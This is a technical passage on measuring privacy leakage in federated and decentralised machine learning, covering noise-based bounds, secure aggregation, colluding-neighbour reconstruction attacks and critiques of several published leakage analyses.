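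Rounding limits the leakage if a participant rounds its update before sending it, because the server never receives the remaining digits. If the server receives the full value and an analyst rounds it only to make the calculation easier, the calculated figure is at most the true leakage, by the data-processing inequality, and can be far too low. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) shows that if the rounding step is larger than the gaps between clusters of data, most points fall into one bin and the estimate is close to zero.

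### When the data are not Gaussian

If the noise is Gaussian, the noise formula gives an upper bound on leakage for any secret with finite variance. Li, Gundersen and colleagues use the fact that the Gaussian has the highest differential entropy of all distributions with a given variance, so h(Z) in step 3 of the derivation can only be smaller if S is not Gaussian. The noise variances in the first table are therefore sufficient for these secrets too, but may be larger than necessary. For a yes-or-no secret coded as +1 or −1 with equal probability, noise of variance 1 gives a bound of 0.5 bits, close to the true 0.49. With noise of variance 0.01, the bound is 3.3 bits, although the secret contains only one bit.

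The formula can underestimate leakage when the noise is not Gaussian. Suppose a clinic adds either +1,000 or −1,000 to each blood pressure at random. The noise has a variance of a million, so the formula gives a leakage of 0.0003 bits. But anyone can see which number the clinic added and subtract it.

Smoother noise causes a smaller error in the same direction. The entropy power of a variable, N(X) = 2^(2h(X))/(2πe), equals its variance if it is Gaussian and is smaller otherwise. The entropy power inequality, which Gavalakis (2022), in *Approximate Discrete Entropy Monotonicity for Log-Concave Sums*, traces back to Shannon, states that for independent X and Y

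N(X + Y) ≥ N(X) + N(Y).

For a Gaussian secret, the leakage is therefore at least ½ log₂(1 + var S / N(R)), so Gaussian noise gives the least leakage for a given variance. If a participant sets the variance to meet a target of 0.1 bits with Gaussian noise but draws the noise from a uniform distribution, the leakage is at least 0.138 bits. With Laplace noise, which is common in differential privacy, it is at least 0.114 bits.

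For sums, the formula gives a minimum rather than an exact value. The leakage about one of m independent, identically distributed terms is the differential entropy of the sum minus that of the sum of the other m − 1. Artstein, Ball, Barthe and Naor proved in 2004 that this difference is at least ½ log₂(m/(m − 1)) for continuous data with finite variance. *Monotonicity of Entropy and Fisher Information* (Courtade, 2016) gives a short proof that extends to vectors. With two uniformly distributed values, the sum leaks 0.72 bits about each, while the formula gives 0.5. The gap closes as m grows because sums of many such terms are approximately Gaussian. Li, Yu and colleagues rely on this when they apply the formula to large groups.

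Stored data are discrete, and until recently it was unclear whether the minimum applied to them for every m. Liu proved that it does, up to an error that vanishes as the entropy of each term grows (*Shannon's problem on the monotonicity of entropy and a Conjecture of Tao*, 2026). Finely rounded gradients have high entropy, so the minimum should nearly hold for them. It fails for low-entropy secrets. If two participants each submit whether they have a condition that affects 1% of people, the sum can't leak half a bit about either, because each answer has an entropy of only 0.08 bits.

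It also fails for sums that wrap around, like hours on a clock. In Liu's example, a value is uniform on such a clock and adding another one leaves the sum uniform, so the sum leaks nothing about any single term. The masks in secure aggregation work this way. The updates themselves don't get this protection, because the protocol must choose a clock large enough to hold their true sum, or the server would get a wrong result.

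A minimum is of little use to a participant, who needs to know the most the sum could leak. Suppose two participants each hold an amount of 1, 10, 100 or 1,000, all equally likely. If the sum is 110, one has 10 and the other has 100. If it is 20, both have 10. On average, the sum leaks 1.25 of the 2 bits in each amount, which is 2.5 times what the formula gives.

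## Following leakage through a protocol without a server

Participants who train without a server exchange numbers with their neighbours many times before they agree. An adversary can combine everything it receives, so a formula for the leakage from one message is not enough. In the simplest example, averaging, each participant holds one private number and they all want to know the mean. Many training methods repeat this computation in every round, with gradients or model weights as the private numbers.

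### What plain averaging reveals

In the usual method, each participant i starts from its private value, xᵢ(0) = sᵢ. In every iteration it sends its current number to its neighbours, then replaces it with a weighted average of its own number and theirs:

xᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t).

The weight Wᵢⱼ is zero unless j is i or a neighbour of i. The weights each participant uses add up to 1. The weights applied to any one participant's number across the network also add up to 1, which keeps the sum of all the numbers constant. If the network is connected and the weights are suitable, all the numbers converge to the mean.

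The first message is the secret itself, so a single corrupt neighbour learns everything before the second iteration begins.

Averaging can also be set up as an optimisation problem in which neighbours must end up with equal numbers, but this alone doesn't keep the participants' values private. Li, Gundersen and colleagues examine one such method, PDMM (the primal-dual method of multipliers). Participant i's first message is sᵢ/(1 + c dᵢ), where sᵢ is its private value, c is a public constant and dᵢ is its number of neighbours. With c = 0.4 and two neighbours, a participant whose value is 135 sends 75, and anyone who knows c and dᵢ can multiply by 1.8 to recover 135.

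### Three kinds of noise

**Independent noise.** Suppose each participant adds its own random number rᵢ to its value before the first iteration and then averages as before. Let X(t) stand for everybody's numbers in iteration t. Since the participants compute X(1), X(2) and so on from X(0) alone, the data-processing inequality gives

I(Sᵢ; X(0), X(1), …, X(T)) = I(Sᵢ; X(0)).

A hundred iterations therefore leak no more than the first. If the values and the noise are independent, the leakage is I(Sᵢ; Sᵢ + Rᵢ), which follows from the noise formula in the previous section. The argument would fail if participants later subtracted their noise to correct the average. Later messages would then depend on the noise separately, and a neighbour could use them to remove some of it from the first message.

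The noise makes the average less accurate because it does not cancel. If each rᵢ has variance σ², the error in the average of n participants has variance σ²/n. For blood pressures with a standard deviation of 20 mmHg, limiting the leakage to 0.1 bits requires noise with a standard deviation of 52 mmHg. The average is then typically off by 16 mmHg with ten participants and by 1.6 mmHg with 1,000.

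Li, Gundersen and colleagues measure accuracy by the mutual information between the true and the noisy average. For Gaussian values and noise, this always equals the leakage about one participant, because averaging over n participants divides both variances by n. If the leakage is 0.1 bits, the result carries only 0.1 bits about the true average, no matter how many people take part. This makes the result look useless even with 1,000 participants, although its error of 1.6 mmHg may be acceptable. The mutual information is so low because it is calculated as if the population mean were already known, and the true average varies around that mean by only 0.6 mmHg. The error in mmHg is a more informative measure of accuracy here.

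With independent noise, the protocol also leaks more than the noisy result alone would. With ten participants and noise of the same variance as the data, the first message leaks 0.5 bits. If a trusted third party added the same total noise and released only the average, the leakage would be 0.07 bits, even to an adversary who knew the other nine values.

To add pairwise noise, each pair of neighbours swaps random numbers over an encrypted channel before the averaging starts. Each participant adds the numbers it received to its value and subtracts the ones it sent. Suppose A holds 120 and B holds 140. A sends B the number 700, and B sends A 300. A then starts from 120 + 300 − 700 = −280, and B from 140 + 700 − 300 = 540. The noise cancels in the total, which is still 260, so the average is exact however large the noise is.

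**Noise in a subspace.** PDMM keeps two auxiliary numbers for each link, one at each end, which push the neighbours towards the same answer. These numbers normally start at zero, but Li, Heusdens and Christensen start them at random values, so each participant's first message contains its private value plus a sum of random numbers.

The average stays exact because the method converges to the right answer from any starting point. With m links there are 2m auxiliary numbers, but the iterations can change them in at most 2n − 1 independent directions. In the remaining directions (the subspace), the random starting values persist, but they only move back and forth between the two ends of each link without affecting the result. The adversary can learn from later messages how the auxiliary numbers change but not where they started, so it can work out a private value only up to the random starting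 numbers from honest neighbours.

The network needs at least as many links as participants to guarantee such a subspace. A star, with everyone connected only to a central server, has too few links. Yu and colleagues conclude that running the same algorithm through a server would bring no privacy benefit.

| | Independent noise | Pairwise noise | Subspace noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Error with variance σ²/n | Exact | Exact |
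| Leakage about one value | From the value plus its own noise | From the sum of the honest group, if the noise is large | Same as pairwise noise |
| Corruption tolerated | All n − 1 others | All neighbours but one | All neighbours but one |
| Encryption | None | First exchange only | First exchange only |
| Extra coordination | None | Neighbours must construct matching noise | None |

"Tolerated" means only that the adversary cannot recover the value exactly. The leakage may still be large.

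No method can compute an exact average and also protect a participant against n − 1 corrupt others, since they could subtract their own values from the total. Li, Gundersen and colleagues therefore recommend independent noise for participants who trust nobody, and one of the other two methods when the result must be exact. If the exact result leaks too much, participants can combine the approaches and accept some error.

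### Why leakage depends on the honest group

A corrupt participant knows the noise on each of its own links, so only noise between two honest participants stays hidden. That noise cancels when the adversary adds up the messages from a whole group of connected honest participants. The leakage therefore depends on which honest participants are still connected to each other after the corrupt ones are removed from the network. The adversary learns the sum of each group's values and, with enough noise, nothing more about those values.

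A moderate amount of noise can bring the leakage close to its minimum. For two honest participants with Gaussian values of variance 1 and shared noise of variance v, the leakage about either value is ½ log₂(2 + 1/v). This is 0.79 bits for v = 1, 0.54 bits for v = 10 and 0.504 bits for v = 100. More noise cannot reduce it below the half bit that the sum of the two values reveals.

In the earlier example of five participants in a line, the corrupt middle one splits the others into two pairs, so each honest value leaks half a bit. One extra link between the pairs would join them into a group of four, and the leakage would fall to 0.21 bits, the same as with a trusted third party. Li, Gundersen and colleagues simulated two networks that differed in a single link and found the same effect. Leakage reached the minimum for an exact average only in the network whose honest participants stayed connected.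 (Their printed equation for this minimum sums over the corrupt participants, but it should sum over the honest ones.)

Networks with similar numbers of links can thus protect their participants very differently. If ten participants form a ring and one is corrupt, the other nine stay connected and each leaks 0.085 bits. Two corrupt participants on opposite sides of the ring split the rest into two groups of four, and each member leaks 0.21 bits. In a star of ten, a corrupt centre disconnects the other nine from one another and learns all their values.

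Li, Yu and colleagues tested this with ten participants, connected by 15 links, who trained an image classifier together. In some networks most participants had similar numbers of links, while in others a few hubs had many links and the rest had few. The adversary corrupted the best-connected participants first. Membership inference succeeded more often as the adversary corrupted more participants, and more often in networks with hubs. In a separate test with 50 participants holding one image each, the researchers tried to reconstruct images from gradients summed over groups of 1 to 16 participants, and the reconstructions got worse as the groups got larger.

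### From averaging to training

Training reuses the private records, so the adversary collects a new group sum every round, and the leakage from one sum does not bound the total leakage. In *When Topology Betrays Privacy*, Yu, Ji and colleagues (2026) cite a criticism by Dekker and co-authors that many security proofs wrongly assume a protocol stays secure over many iterations if a single summation is secure.

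Yu and colleagues analyse the whole series for training based on PDMM and a related method, ADMM. Each participant i keeps its own weights wᵢ and adjusts them to reduce its training error fᵢ, while auxiliary vectors zᵢⱼ on the links pull neighbours' weights together. After each adjustment,

∇fᵢ(wᵢ) + Σⱼ (±zᵢⱼ) + ρ dᵢ wᵢ = 0,

where ∇fᵢ is the gradient, ρ is a constant, and the sign depends on the direction of the link. Someone who knows the weights and all the auxiliary vectors can solve this for the gradient. Participants therefore choose the starting vectors at random, with variance σ², and encrypt them. After that they send only the changes, unencrypted.

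The adversary consists of the corrupt participants and an eavesdropper on every link. It can work out everyone's weights in every round, and it learns the following about an honest participant's gradients:

- **Noisy gradients.** It gets each gradient plus the random starting vectors on the links to honest neighbours.
- **Gradient differences.** The noise is the same in every round, so subtracting one noisy gradient from the next gives the exact change. If a coordinate of the gradient is 2.0 and then 1.5, and the noise is 500, the adversary sees 502.0 and 501.5 and learns the change of −0.5.
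- **Group sums.** The noise cancels across an honest group, which leaves the exact sum of the group's gradients in each round.

The theorem places the leakage about a participant's inputs between two limits:

leakage if every gradient is visible ≥ leakage of the decentralised protocol ≥ leakage from the weights, gradient differences and group sums.

All three quantities also count the corrupt participants' own data. The leakage reaches its upper limit if σ² = 0, because the noisy gradients then contain no noise. It approaches its lower limit as σ² grows without bound and the noisy gradients become useless on their own.

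Yu and colleagues equate the upper limit on leakage with the leakage of server-based training, and so conclude that decentralised training never leaks more. This claim assumes that the server receives every gradient openly, without secure aggregation. A server that received only the sum would not receive any individual participant's gradient differences, which the decentralised protocol reveals. The proof also assumes that the weights and gradients are the same in both systems, but a real server-based run would pass through different weights and so produce different gradients.

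The advantage also disappears if only one honest participant remains, since the sum for a group of one is that participant's gradient.

### No gap for logistic regression

In the readmission model, a single patient's weight gradient is (p − ℓ)x. Only the prediction p changes between rounds, so the difference between two gradients reveals the record x as fully as the gradient itself does. For the patient aged 62 with a blood pressure of 140, suppose p rises from 0.80 to 0.85. The weight gradient changes by (3.1, 7) and the bias gradient by 0.05. Dividing the first change by the second gives the record, (62, 140).

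Yu and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with 60 participants who held one record each. The reconstruction error was at the same level with and without a server throughout training.

Although the label ℓ cancels in the difference, the adversary can still learn about the labels from the group sum. By now it knows every record in the group and everyone's weights, so it can calculate each prediction p. Subtracting the predictions' contribution from the group sum leaves Σ ℓx, the sum of the readmitted patients' records. In a small group with distinct records, the adversary can usually work out from this sum who those patients are.

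### What attacks on neural networks found

Yu and colleagues could not calculate the gap for neural networks, so they compared reconstruction attacks. They scored the reconstructed images by structural similarity, which is 1 for a perfect copy and around 0 for an unrelated image.

A small amount of noise was enough to make the noisy gradients the least useful target for an attacker. With handwritten digits, a starting variance of 10⁻⁵ did this without reducing the model's accuracy. Attacks on gradient differences produced worse images than attacks on full gradients for batches of one, two, four and eight images. Attacks on differences also became less effective as training went on, because the weights settle and successive gradients become almost equal. Against an open server, the attack worked about as well late in training as early on.

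The attack is difficult partly because the attacker can no longer read the label from the sign of the gradient and has to try every possible label. Group sums were also harder to invert than individual gradients, especially for larger groups. The same pattern held for other image sets, larger networks, two other reconstruction methods and membership inference. The gap narrowed as more participants were corrupted and closed when only one honest participant remained.

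These experiments show that the attacks become harder, but not that the mutual information is smaller. If no two possible datasets produce the same series of gradient differences, those differences contain all the information about the dataset, just as the full gradients do. Combining gradient differences with group sums did not improve the images, even though the two together contain at least as much information as either alone. This suggests that the attacks left information unused, so a stronger attack might narrow the gap.

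### Four configurations compared

Ji and colleagues compare training with and without a server, each with and without secure aggregation. They take a participant's gradient as the secret, assume independent Gaussian gradients with equal variance, and average the leakage over all honest participants. In the decentralised cases one participant is corrupt. Their ordering, from most to least leakage, is:

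1. a server that receives gradients openly;
2. no server, with gradients sent openly to neighbours;
3. no server, with secure aggregation among neighbours;
4. a server with secure aggregation.

The first two are equal only if every participant is connected to every other, as are the last two. In the open cases, a corrupt server sees every gradient, while a corrupt participant sees only its neighbours', so the average leakage without a server is the leakage to a server multiplied by the network's density, the fraction of possible links that exist.

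For secure aggregation through a server, the proof gives ½ log(2πe (n − 1)/(n − 2)). The factor 2πe should have cancelled when one differential entropy was subtracted from the other. The correct value is ½ log₂((n − 1)/(n − 2)), or 0.085 bits per coordinate for ten participants, while the printed formula gives 2.13 bits. The same factor appears in the decentralised formula, so the error doesn't change which of the two values is larger.

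The corrected formulas give only a small difference in average leakage between the two protected cases. Suppose that each of ten participants has four neighbours with equal weights. A corrupt participant can subtract its own gradient from the aggregate to get the sum of its neighbours' gradients, which leaks 0.21 bits about each neighbour and nothing about the other five participants. The average over all nine is 0.092 bits, compared with 0.085 bits with a server. But the leakage about each neighbour is more than twice what it would be with a server. This calculation covers a single exchange, and repeated averaging would reveal more.

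Ji and colleagues also plot each configuration's leakage relative to the open server's. For continuous gradients, the open server's leakage is infinite because the server sees the exact gradient. The true ratio is therefore zero for both protected cases (as long as each participant has at least two neighbours) and undefined for open decentralised training. The plotted values are finite only because an estimator working from 1,000 samples returns a finite number. With rounded gradients the ratios are defined, but for the protected cases they depend on the rounding step.

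The reconstruction test does not have this problem. Ten participants trained ResNet18, a common image classifier, on three image sets, and the adversary had four neighbours. Ranked by image similarity, the reconstructions followed the predicted order, with the best from the open server and the worst from the server with secure aggregation. Without a server or secure aggregation, reconstructions were better in denser networks, and in a fully connected network they were nearly as good as those from the open server.

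With secure aggregation, the effect of network density is less clear because the paper contradicts itself. The simulation section says that leakage falls as the network becomes denser, but the discussion of the attacks says that sparser networks give better protection. The formula supports the first claim, since the average in the example above falls from 0.092 to 0.086 bits with eight neighbours instead of four.

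### Does removing the server improve privacy?

In *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning*, Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso (2022) studied the averaging method of Lian and colleagues. They found that decentralised training offers no privacy advantage and tends to make privacy worse, since any participant can attack its neighbours much as a server could. Yu and colleagues and Ji and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion.

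One proposed reason for greater leakage without a server is that nearby participants influence each other's models too strongly. In a chain of five participants who average with equal weights, an update from the far end reaches the first participant with a weight of 1/54, while the immediate neighbour's update has a weight of 1/2. A server would give each of the five a weight of 1/5. The exchanged models are therefore less mixed than a server's global model, and reveal more about nearby participants.

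Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about who is corrupt. Ji and colleagues assume a corrupt server in the open case and one corrupt participant in the decentralised case. They object that Pasquini and colleagues assume an honest server, when the lack of a trusted server is a main reason to decentralise. Pasquini and colleagues ask what an ordinary participant can learn. With an honest server, the participant sees only the combined model, but without a server it sees its neighbours' individual updates.

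Both comparisons are reasonable, and a simple calculation connects them. A corrupt participant with four neighbours among nine others sees 44% of their updates, while a corrupt server that receives unprotected updates sees all of them. Suppose that exactly one participant is corrupt. Removing the server then lowers the expected number of exposed updates only if the server had a more than 44% chance of being corrupt. This threshold is lower in a sparser network and higher with several corrupt participants.

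The studies also differ in their protocols. Yu and colleagues' result depends on hidden random vectors that the averaging method does not have, so it doesn't contradict what Pasquini and colleagues found for that method. Yu and colleagues say these differences make a direct comparison difficult. Pasquini and colleagues also consider active adversaries, who can manipulate their neighbours' models, whereas the mutual information analyses cover only passive ones.

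Researchers also disagree about topology. Ji and colleagues argue that the earlier comparison implicitly excludes honest participants two links away from a corrupt one. Pasquini and colleagues tested random networks, grids in which everyone has four neighbours, and a real social network of 32 people. They reported that a network must be fully connected to give protection comparable to a server's. This agrees with the ordering above if the server uses secure aggregation.

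The choice of attack also matters. Pasquini and colleagues measured membership inference with a simple threshold on the model's output because it takes little computation. They expected stronger attacks to raise the success rate in both settings without changing the difference much. Ji and colleagues consider this kind of test unreliable. When they ran two membership tests on open training with and without a server, the results were inconsistent. Neither group has shown that its preferred attack extracts nearly all the information in the messages.

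### Colluding neighbours and secure aggregation

The 2026 study by Yu, Ji and colleagues weakens the case for decentralised training, although three of its four authors had earlier written in favour of it. The study examines secure aggregation within neighbourhoods, where each participant learns only a weighted sum of its neighbours' models. A corrupt participant with only one honest neighbour can subtract the other models from the sum and recover that neighbour's model. The main result is that colluding participants can often recover individual models even when each of them has several honest neighbours.

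Suppose three corrupt participants receive the sums B + C, C + D and B + D. Adding the first and third and subtracting the second gives 2B, and similar combinations give C and D. For Gaussian values, each sum alone leaks only half a bit per coordinate about each of its terms, but the three together reveal B, C and D exactly. If B, C and D were connected to each other and used cancelling noise to compute the overall average, the corrupt participants would learn only their total, which leaks 0.29 bits per coordinate about each.

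In practice, the adversary may not know whose models are in a sum or with what weights. Yu, Ji and colleagues show that finding both is a version of the hidden subset sum problem, which cryptographers have studied for decades. After scaling, the weights are small whole numbers, and the same weights apply to every coordinate of the model. The attack recovers the weights using lattice reduction, a technique for finding short vectors in a grid of points, and then solves for the models.

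The attack succeeded on image, tabular and text tasks in sparse networks. In the first round, all participants start from the same known weights, so the adversary can calculate each participant's exact update and use it to try to reconstruct that participant's data. In later rounds, the adversary recovers the locally trained models, but not the updates that produced them.

The attack requires at least as many corrupt participants as honest ones in the part of the network it targets, and the sums they receive must differ enough to give independent equations. In a fully connected network with equal weights, all corrupt participants receive the same sum, so collusion adds no new equations. This gives as much protection as a server with secure aggregation, but 100 participants need 4,950 links among themselves, compared with 100 links to a server.

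## Bounding what a sum of updates reveals

Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Capacity of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning*, express the guarantee of secure aggregation as a conditional mutual information of zero. Let X₁, …, X_N be the updates, and suppose the server colludes with some of the participants, whose updates are X_C. If M stands for all the masked updates and keys that the server and its accomplices see, then

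I(X₁, …, X_N; M | X₁ + … + X_N, X_C) = 0.

An adversary that already knows the sum and its accomplices' updates gains nothing from the other messages.

The guarantee holds for any distribution of the updates and against unlimited computing power, as long as the participants have private channels and truly random keys. Protection against more accomplices requires more keys. Yi and colleagues prove that N participants facing a server with up to c accomplices need at least N(N − 1)/(N − c) random symbols for each coordinate of the update. Ten participants therefore need at least 9 symbols with no accomplices, 18 with five and 45 with eight. Practical systems agree on keys by public-key methods, so their guarantee depends on the encryption being secure.

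The server therefore learns about an honest participant's update only from the sum, but the guarantee does not limit how much the sum reveals.

### A bound for a single round

Elkordy and colleagues set out to find such a limit. They define the leakage in a round as the mutual information between one participant's update and the sum, given the sums from earlier rounds. If each of N participants sends its average gradient over a batch of B records, their bound in nats is

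leakage ≤ (d*/2) ln(N/(N − 1)) + C₀ d*/((N − 1)B).

Here d* is the rank of the gradient's covariance matrix, which is the number of non-redundant coordinates (r in the earlier formula for correlated updates). C₀ is a constant that depends on how the gradients are distributed.

The proof has four steps:

1. Remove the redundant coordinates and "whiten" the rest, which means transforming them so that each has variance 1 and no two are correlated. This doesn't change the mutual information.
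2. Write the leakage as the differential entropy of the sum of all N updates minus that of the sum of the other N − 1. Rescaling both sums to variance 1 produces the first term of the bound and leaves the difference between two rescaled entropies.
3. The larger sum's rescaled entropy is at most that of a Gaussian with the same variance.
4. The smaller sum adds up the gradients of (N − 1)B records, so it is close to Gaussian. A version of the central limit theorem for entropy limits the shortfall to C₀ d*/((N − 1)B).

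The first term is the Gaussian formula for sums from an earlier section. For continuous data, the true leakage in a round is at least this large, so it lies between the first term and the whole bound if the theorem's assumptions hold.

Both terms shrink roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N counts only the honest participants who stay until the end of the round. If 30 participants start, 10 drop out and 5 of the rest collude with the server, N is 15.

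The batch size B appears only in the second term. A larger batch reduces the variation in every participant's update by the same factor, so with Gaussian gradients it doesn't change the leakage about a participant's update. It does protect individual records, because each one makes up a smaller share of the sum.

A bigger model raises the bound only if d* grows too. Consider a linear classifier for MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits in ten classes. It has 7,850 weights, but the prediction errors for the ten classes always add up to zero, so d* is at most 9 × 785 = 7,065. With 20 participants, the first term is at most 261 bits about one participant's update. If each participant uses a batch of 32, the sum covers 640 records, and the same formula gives about 8 bits about each record. The sum would need about 5,100 participants to bring the first term below one bit for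 a whole update.

Elkordy and colleagues prove that C₀ exists but don't give its value. The value matters because the second term is larger than the first whenever C₀ exceeds about B/2, or 16 for a batch of 32. C₀ grows with the average fourth power of the whitened coordinates. That average is 3 for a Gaussian coordinate and at least 100 for a mean-zero coordinate that equals zero on 99% of records.

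### What the bound assumes

The theorem assumes that all participants draw their records from the same distribution. A children's hospital that trains with general hospitals would violate this assumption. The proof could extend to independent participants with different distributions, but the bound would then depend on all the distributions in a complicated way.

The whitened coordinates must also be independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. Gaussian gradients satisfy it. (A second version of the theorem replaces independence with a condition on the shape of the density. Its constants have explicit formulas, but these require the differential entropy of a single record's gradient, which is just as hard to obtain.)

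Elkordy and colleagues justify the independence assumption with earlier models of gradient noise that require a smooth loss function. As they acknowledge, this requirement excludes networks with ReLU neurons. When a ReLU neuron outputs zero for a record, all of its gradient entries become zero at the same time, so those entries can't be independent.

ReLU neurons can invalidate the bound. If a neuron outputs zero for every record that the other participants use in a round, the sum reveals the target's gradient for that neuron exactly. If this event has positive probability, the mutual information is infinite for continuous data and no finite C₀ exists. With 32-bit numbers the leakage is finite, and a rare event adds very little to the average, but the low average does not protect the person whose record is exposed.

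### Tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Elkordy and colleagues tested the predicted trends on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with up to 50 participants in the main tests. They used linear models, ReLU networks and a convolutional network with 82,554 weights, although only the linear models satisfy the smoothness assumption. They estimated leakage with MINE, which trains a neural network to estimate mutual information from samples. The next section examines how reliable such estimates are.

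An earlier section converted the 5% limit for CIFAR-10 into bits. The table adds the 2% limit for MNIST, which also applies to batches of 32 and more than 20 participants:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated entropy of one image | 567 bits | 1,403 bits |
| Estimated entropy of a batch of 32 | 18,144 bits | 44,896 bits |
| Reported limit on leakage per round | 2%, or 363 bits | 5%, or 2,245 bits |
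| Entropy of the choice of batch | 209 bits | 201 bits |

Whether a given image was in the batch amounts to at most one bit of information, and the labels of all 32 images together amount to at most 106 bits. So even the smaller limit of 363 bits doesn't rule out the server learning all the labels and confirming that many of the images were in the batch.

The last row of the table shows a problem with the estimates. For each estimate, the participants kept the same local data and repeatedly drew new batches from it. A participant with 1,000 photographs can choose 32 of them in about 2²⁰¹ ways, so its update has at most 201 bits of entropy in this test, and the sum can't leak more than that about the update. For batches of 16, the paper reports leakage of around 4% on MNIST and 12% on CIFAR-10, or 363 and 2,694 bits. The choice of batch has only 119 bits of entropy on MNIST and 115 on CIFAR-10.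 If nothing else was random, the estimates were too high by factors of at least 3 and 23.

The reported effect of batch size is also hard to interpret because the denominator of the percentage grew with the batch. On both data sets, the percentage fell below 1% when batches grew from 16 to 256 images, but 1% of a batch of 256 MNIST images is 1,452 bits, four times the 363 bits reported for a batch of 16. Larger batches may therefore have leaked as many bits or more. With federated averaging, where the denominator stayed the same, the estimate fell by more than half.

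The evidence that more participants reduce leakage is better. The estimates fell as participants were added for every model, including when participants had different data, such as handwriting from different people. Elkordy and colleagues also ran a reconstruction attack on the summed gradients, and the quality of the recovered digits fell at almost the same rate as the estimated leakage. How fast leakage falls is less certain. In a test with a linear model and almost no added noise, the estimate fell only fivefold between 2 and 1,000 participants, from 0.234% to 0.046%, while the first term of the bound falls almost 700-fold. The smallest estimates may be mostly estimation error.

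That test also compared the protection that other participants provide with the protection that noise provides. With 1,000 participants, the estimated leakage was below 0.05% at both ε = 10 and ε = 5,000, but the model's accuracy was below 50% at ε = 10 and above 90% at ε = 5,000. Elkordy and colleagues conclude that a large group can provide the same privacy as noise without the loss of accuracy. This is true only if privacy means average leakage, since differential privacy with ε = 5,000 allows practically any disclosure.

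### An audit that treats other updates as noise

Ngo, Östman and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks*, object that the bound cannot be computed. They treat the sum of the other participants' updates as noise and ask how well a server can distinguish two possible updates from the same participant. Their standard is local differential privacy, which requires that for any two updates x and x′ and any set E of possible sums,

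P(sum in E | x) ≤ e^ε P(sum in E | x′) + δ.

The parameter δ allows a small exception to the limit set by ε. The audit works as follows:

1. The server simulates 25,000 updates on data like the participants' and estimates the mean and covariance of the noise.
2. It searches a smaller set of simulated updates for the two that are easiest to tell apart.
3. One of the two goes into a sum with the other participants' updates, and the server guesses which one it was.
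4. After 5,000 trials, the error rates give a lower limit on ε for each δ.

The audit covered only the first round of training, before the server could accumulate observations. Between 60 and 90 participants trained single-layer networks on ADULT, a set of personal records with 104 features, and on the EMNIST collection of handwritten digits. The ADULT model had 210 weights and the EMNIST model had 7,850.

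On ADULT, the server could keep both its false positive and false negative rates as low as 0.5%, and on EMNIST they were lower still. At ε = 7, which lets probabilities differ by a factor of about 1,100, δ was still above 0.1. Increasing the number of participants from 60 to 90 made little difference. The true ε may be even higher, because 5,000 trials can't demonstrate a value above about 7.2 even if the server makes no mistakes.

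The audit tested whether the server could distinguish two complete updates, each computed from about 300 ADULT records, when it knew both candidates exactly. Despite the paper's title, it didn't test whether the server can detect a single record. If records contribute independently, replacing one typical record out of 300 changes the update by about a seventeenth as much as replacing all of them. Under the Gaussian approximation, error rates of 0.5% would rise to about 44%, which is close to guessing. The audit is therefore strong evidence that a sum of 90 updates doesn't hide a participant's dataset as a whole, but weak evidence about whether it hides individual patients in a large hospital.

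Ngo and colleagues also assume that updates are independent, and argue that any dependence would only make privacy worse. The two-bit example shows that this is not always true, because two bits that are always opposite always sum to 1, so their sum leaks nothing.

### An example with 300 other participants

A simplified version of one of the simulations by Ngo and colleagues compares the two measures directly. A participant sends an update with 300 independent coordinates, each with variance 1 and a value between 0 and 4. Another 300 participants send updates with the same variance, and the server sees the total.

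In each coordinate, the noise from the others has variance 300. If it is roughly Gaussian, the leakage about the whole update is at most

300 × ½ log₂(1 + 1/300) ≈ 0.72 bits.

Suppose the update is either 0 in every coordinate or 4 in every coordinate, and the server tries to tell which. In a single coordinate, a difference of 4 is hard to see because the noise has a standard deviation of 17.3. But averaging all 300 coordinates keeps the difference at 4 and reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 17.3/√300 ≈ 1. If the server sets its threshold halfway, at 2, it makes a mistake only when the averaged noise exceeds two standard deviations in the wrong direction, which happens 2.3% of the time for each candidate.

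These results are compatible because the 0.72 bits are an average over all the updates the participant might send, and an update with 4 in every coordinate is extraordinarily unlikely. Two typical updates are much closer together, and the server would mistake either one for the other about 24% of the time. But if the server already knows that the update is one of the two extremes, each equally likely, the sum leaks at least 0.84 bits of the one bit left to learn.

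The same calculation for other numbers of coordinates gives:

| Coordinates | Leakage, at most | Error rate for the two extremes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.24 bits | 12% each way |
| 200 | 0.48 bits | 5.1% each way |
| 300 | 0.72 bits | 2.3% each way |
| 3,000 | 7.2 bits | About 1 in 8 billion each way |

Both measures depend on the ratio of coordinates to participants, so leakage scales the same way under each, but the two teams draw opposite conclusions. Elkordy and colleagues emphasise that leakage falls as participants join, while Ngo and colleagues emphasise that models usually have far more weights than there are participants.

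Ngo and colleagues also show more generally that if updates can take any value up to some maximum length and the noise is Gaussian, the two most distinguishable updates are at least 2√(d/n) standard deviations apart, where d is the number of coordinates and n the number of other participants. Keeping the error rate in telling these two apart at 40% or more would require at least 16 other participants per coordinate, or about 126,000 for the EMNIST model.

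### Several rounds with changing participants

Elkordy and colleagues bound the leakage over a whole training run by multiplying the single-round bound by the number of rounds, T. In their tests, the estimated leakage also grew linearly with T. This favours methods that need few rounds. To reach 85% accuracy on MNIST, a linear model trained by sharing single gradients leaked an estimated 0.11% of the entropy of a participant's dataset, or about 750 bits. Federated averaging reached the same accuracy while leaking an estimated 0.058%, or about 395 bits.

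They also suggest selecting only some of the participants in each round, so that each one takes part less often. Even by their own bound, this hardly helps, because a sum over fewer participants reveals more about each one. With 100 participants and 100 rounds, the first term totals 0.73 bits per coordinate if everyone takes part in every round. If only ten take part per round, each participant joins about ten rounds, and the total is 0.76 bits.

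Changing the group can also make the bound fail. The proof assumes that the participants' new gradients are independent of each other given all the earlier sums, which may not be true when they reuse their data. Suppose A and B take part in the first round, B and C in the second, and A and C in the third, and their updates hardly change from round to round. The server can then solve for each update, as the colluding neighbours did in the previous section. A took part in two rounds with one other person each time, so the first term allows one bit per coordinate in total. But the server has recovered A's update almost exactly.

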